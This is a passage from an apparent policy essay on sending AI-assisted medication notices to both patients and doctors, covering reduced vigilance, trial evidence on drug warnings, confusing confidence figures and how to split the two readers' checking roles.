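Under the double route, each person may relax because the other is checking, but the expert would have to relax a lot to cancel out the benefit. In the first invented example, her share of errors caught would have to fall from 27% to 14% before the two together did worse than she used to do alone. With full review, a smaller fall, from 54% to 46%, would be enough. The risk is therefore more serious where the expert is already good.

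The trials of drug warnings are only partly reassuring. Writing to patients with dementia as well as their doctors made no detectable difference, for better or worse, and the pharmacist-led trial that informed both patients and doctors had good results. But these trials counted how many patients stopped a drug and didn't measure how carefully the doctors checked.

Confusion is a more practical worry. A patient who reads that the system was "72% confident" may not know whether that is good news, and a doctor who hasn't seen the patient's copy can't explain it. Bar-Ilan University's article also warns against AI-assisted consent that merely transfers responsibility to the patient. A second notice could easily do that if the hospital later argued that the patient should have caught the mistake.

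Both problems are smaller if the notices give the patient and the doctor different jobs. The patient's notice could list the medicines and diagnoses the system used, ask her to correct any errors, and name the doctor responsible for choosing the drug. The doctor's notice could include a copy of the patient's and a line such as "We have asked the patient to check her medicines, but not the dose."
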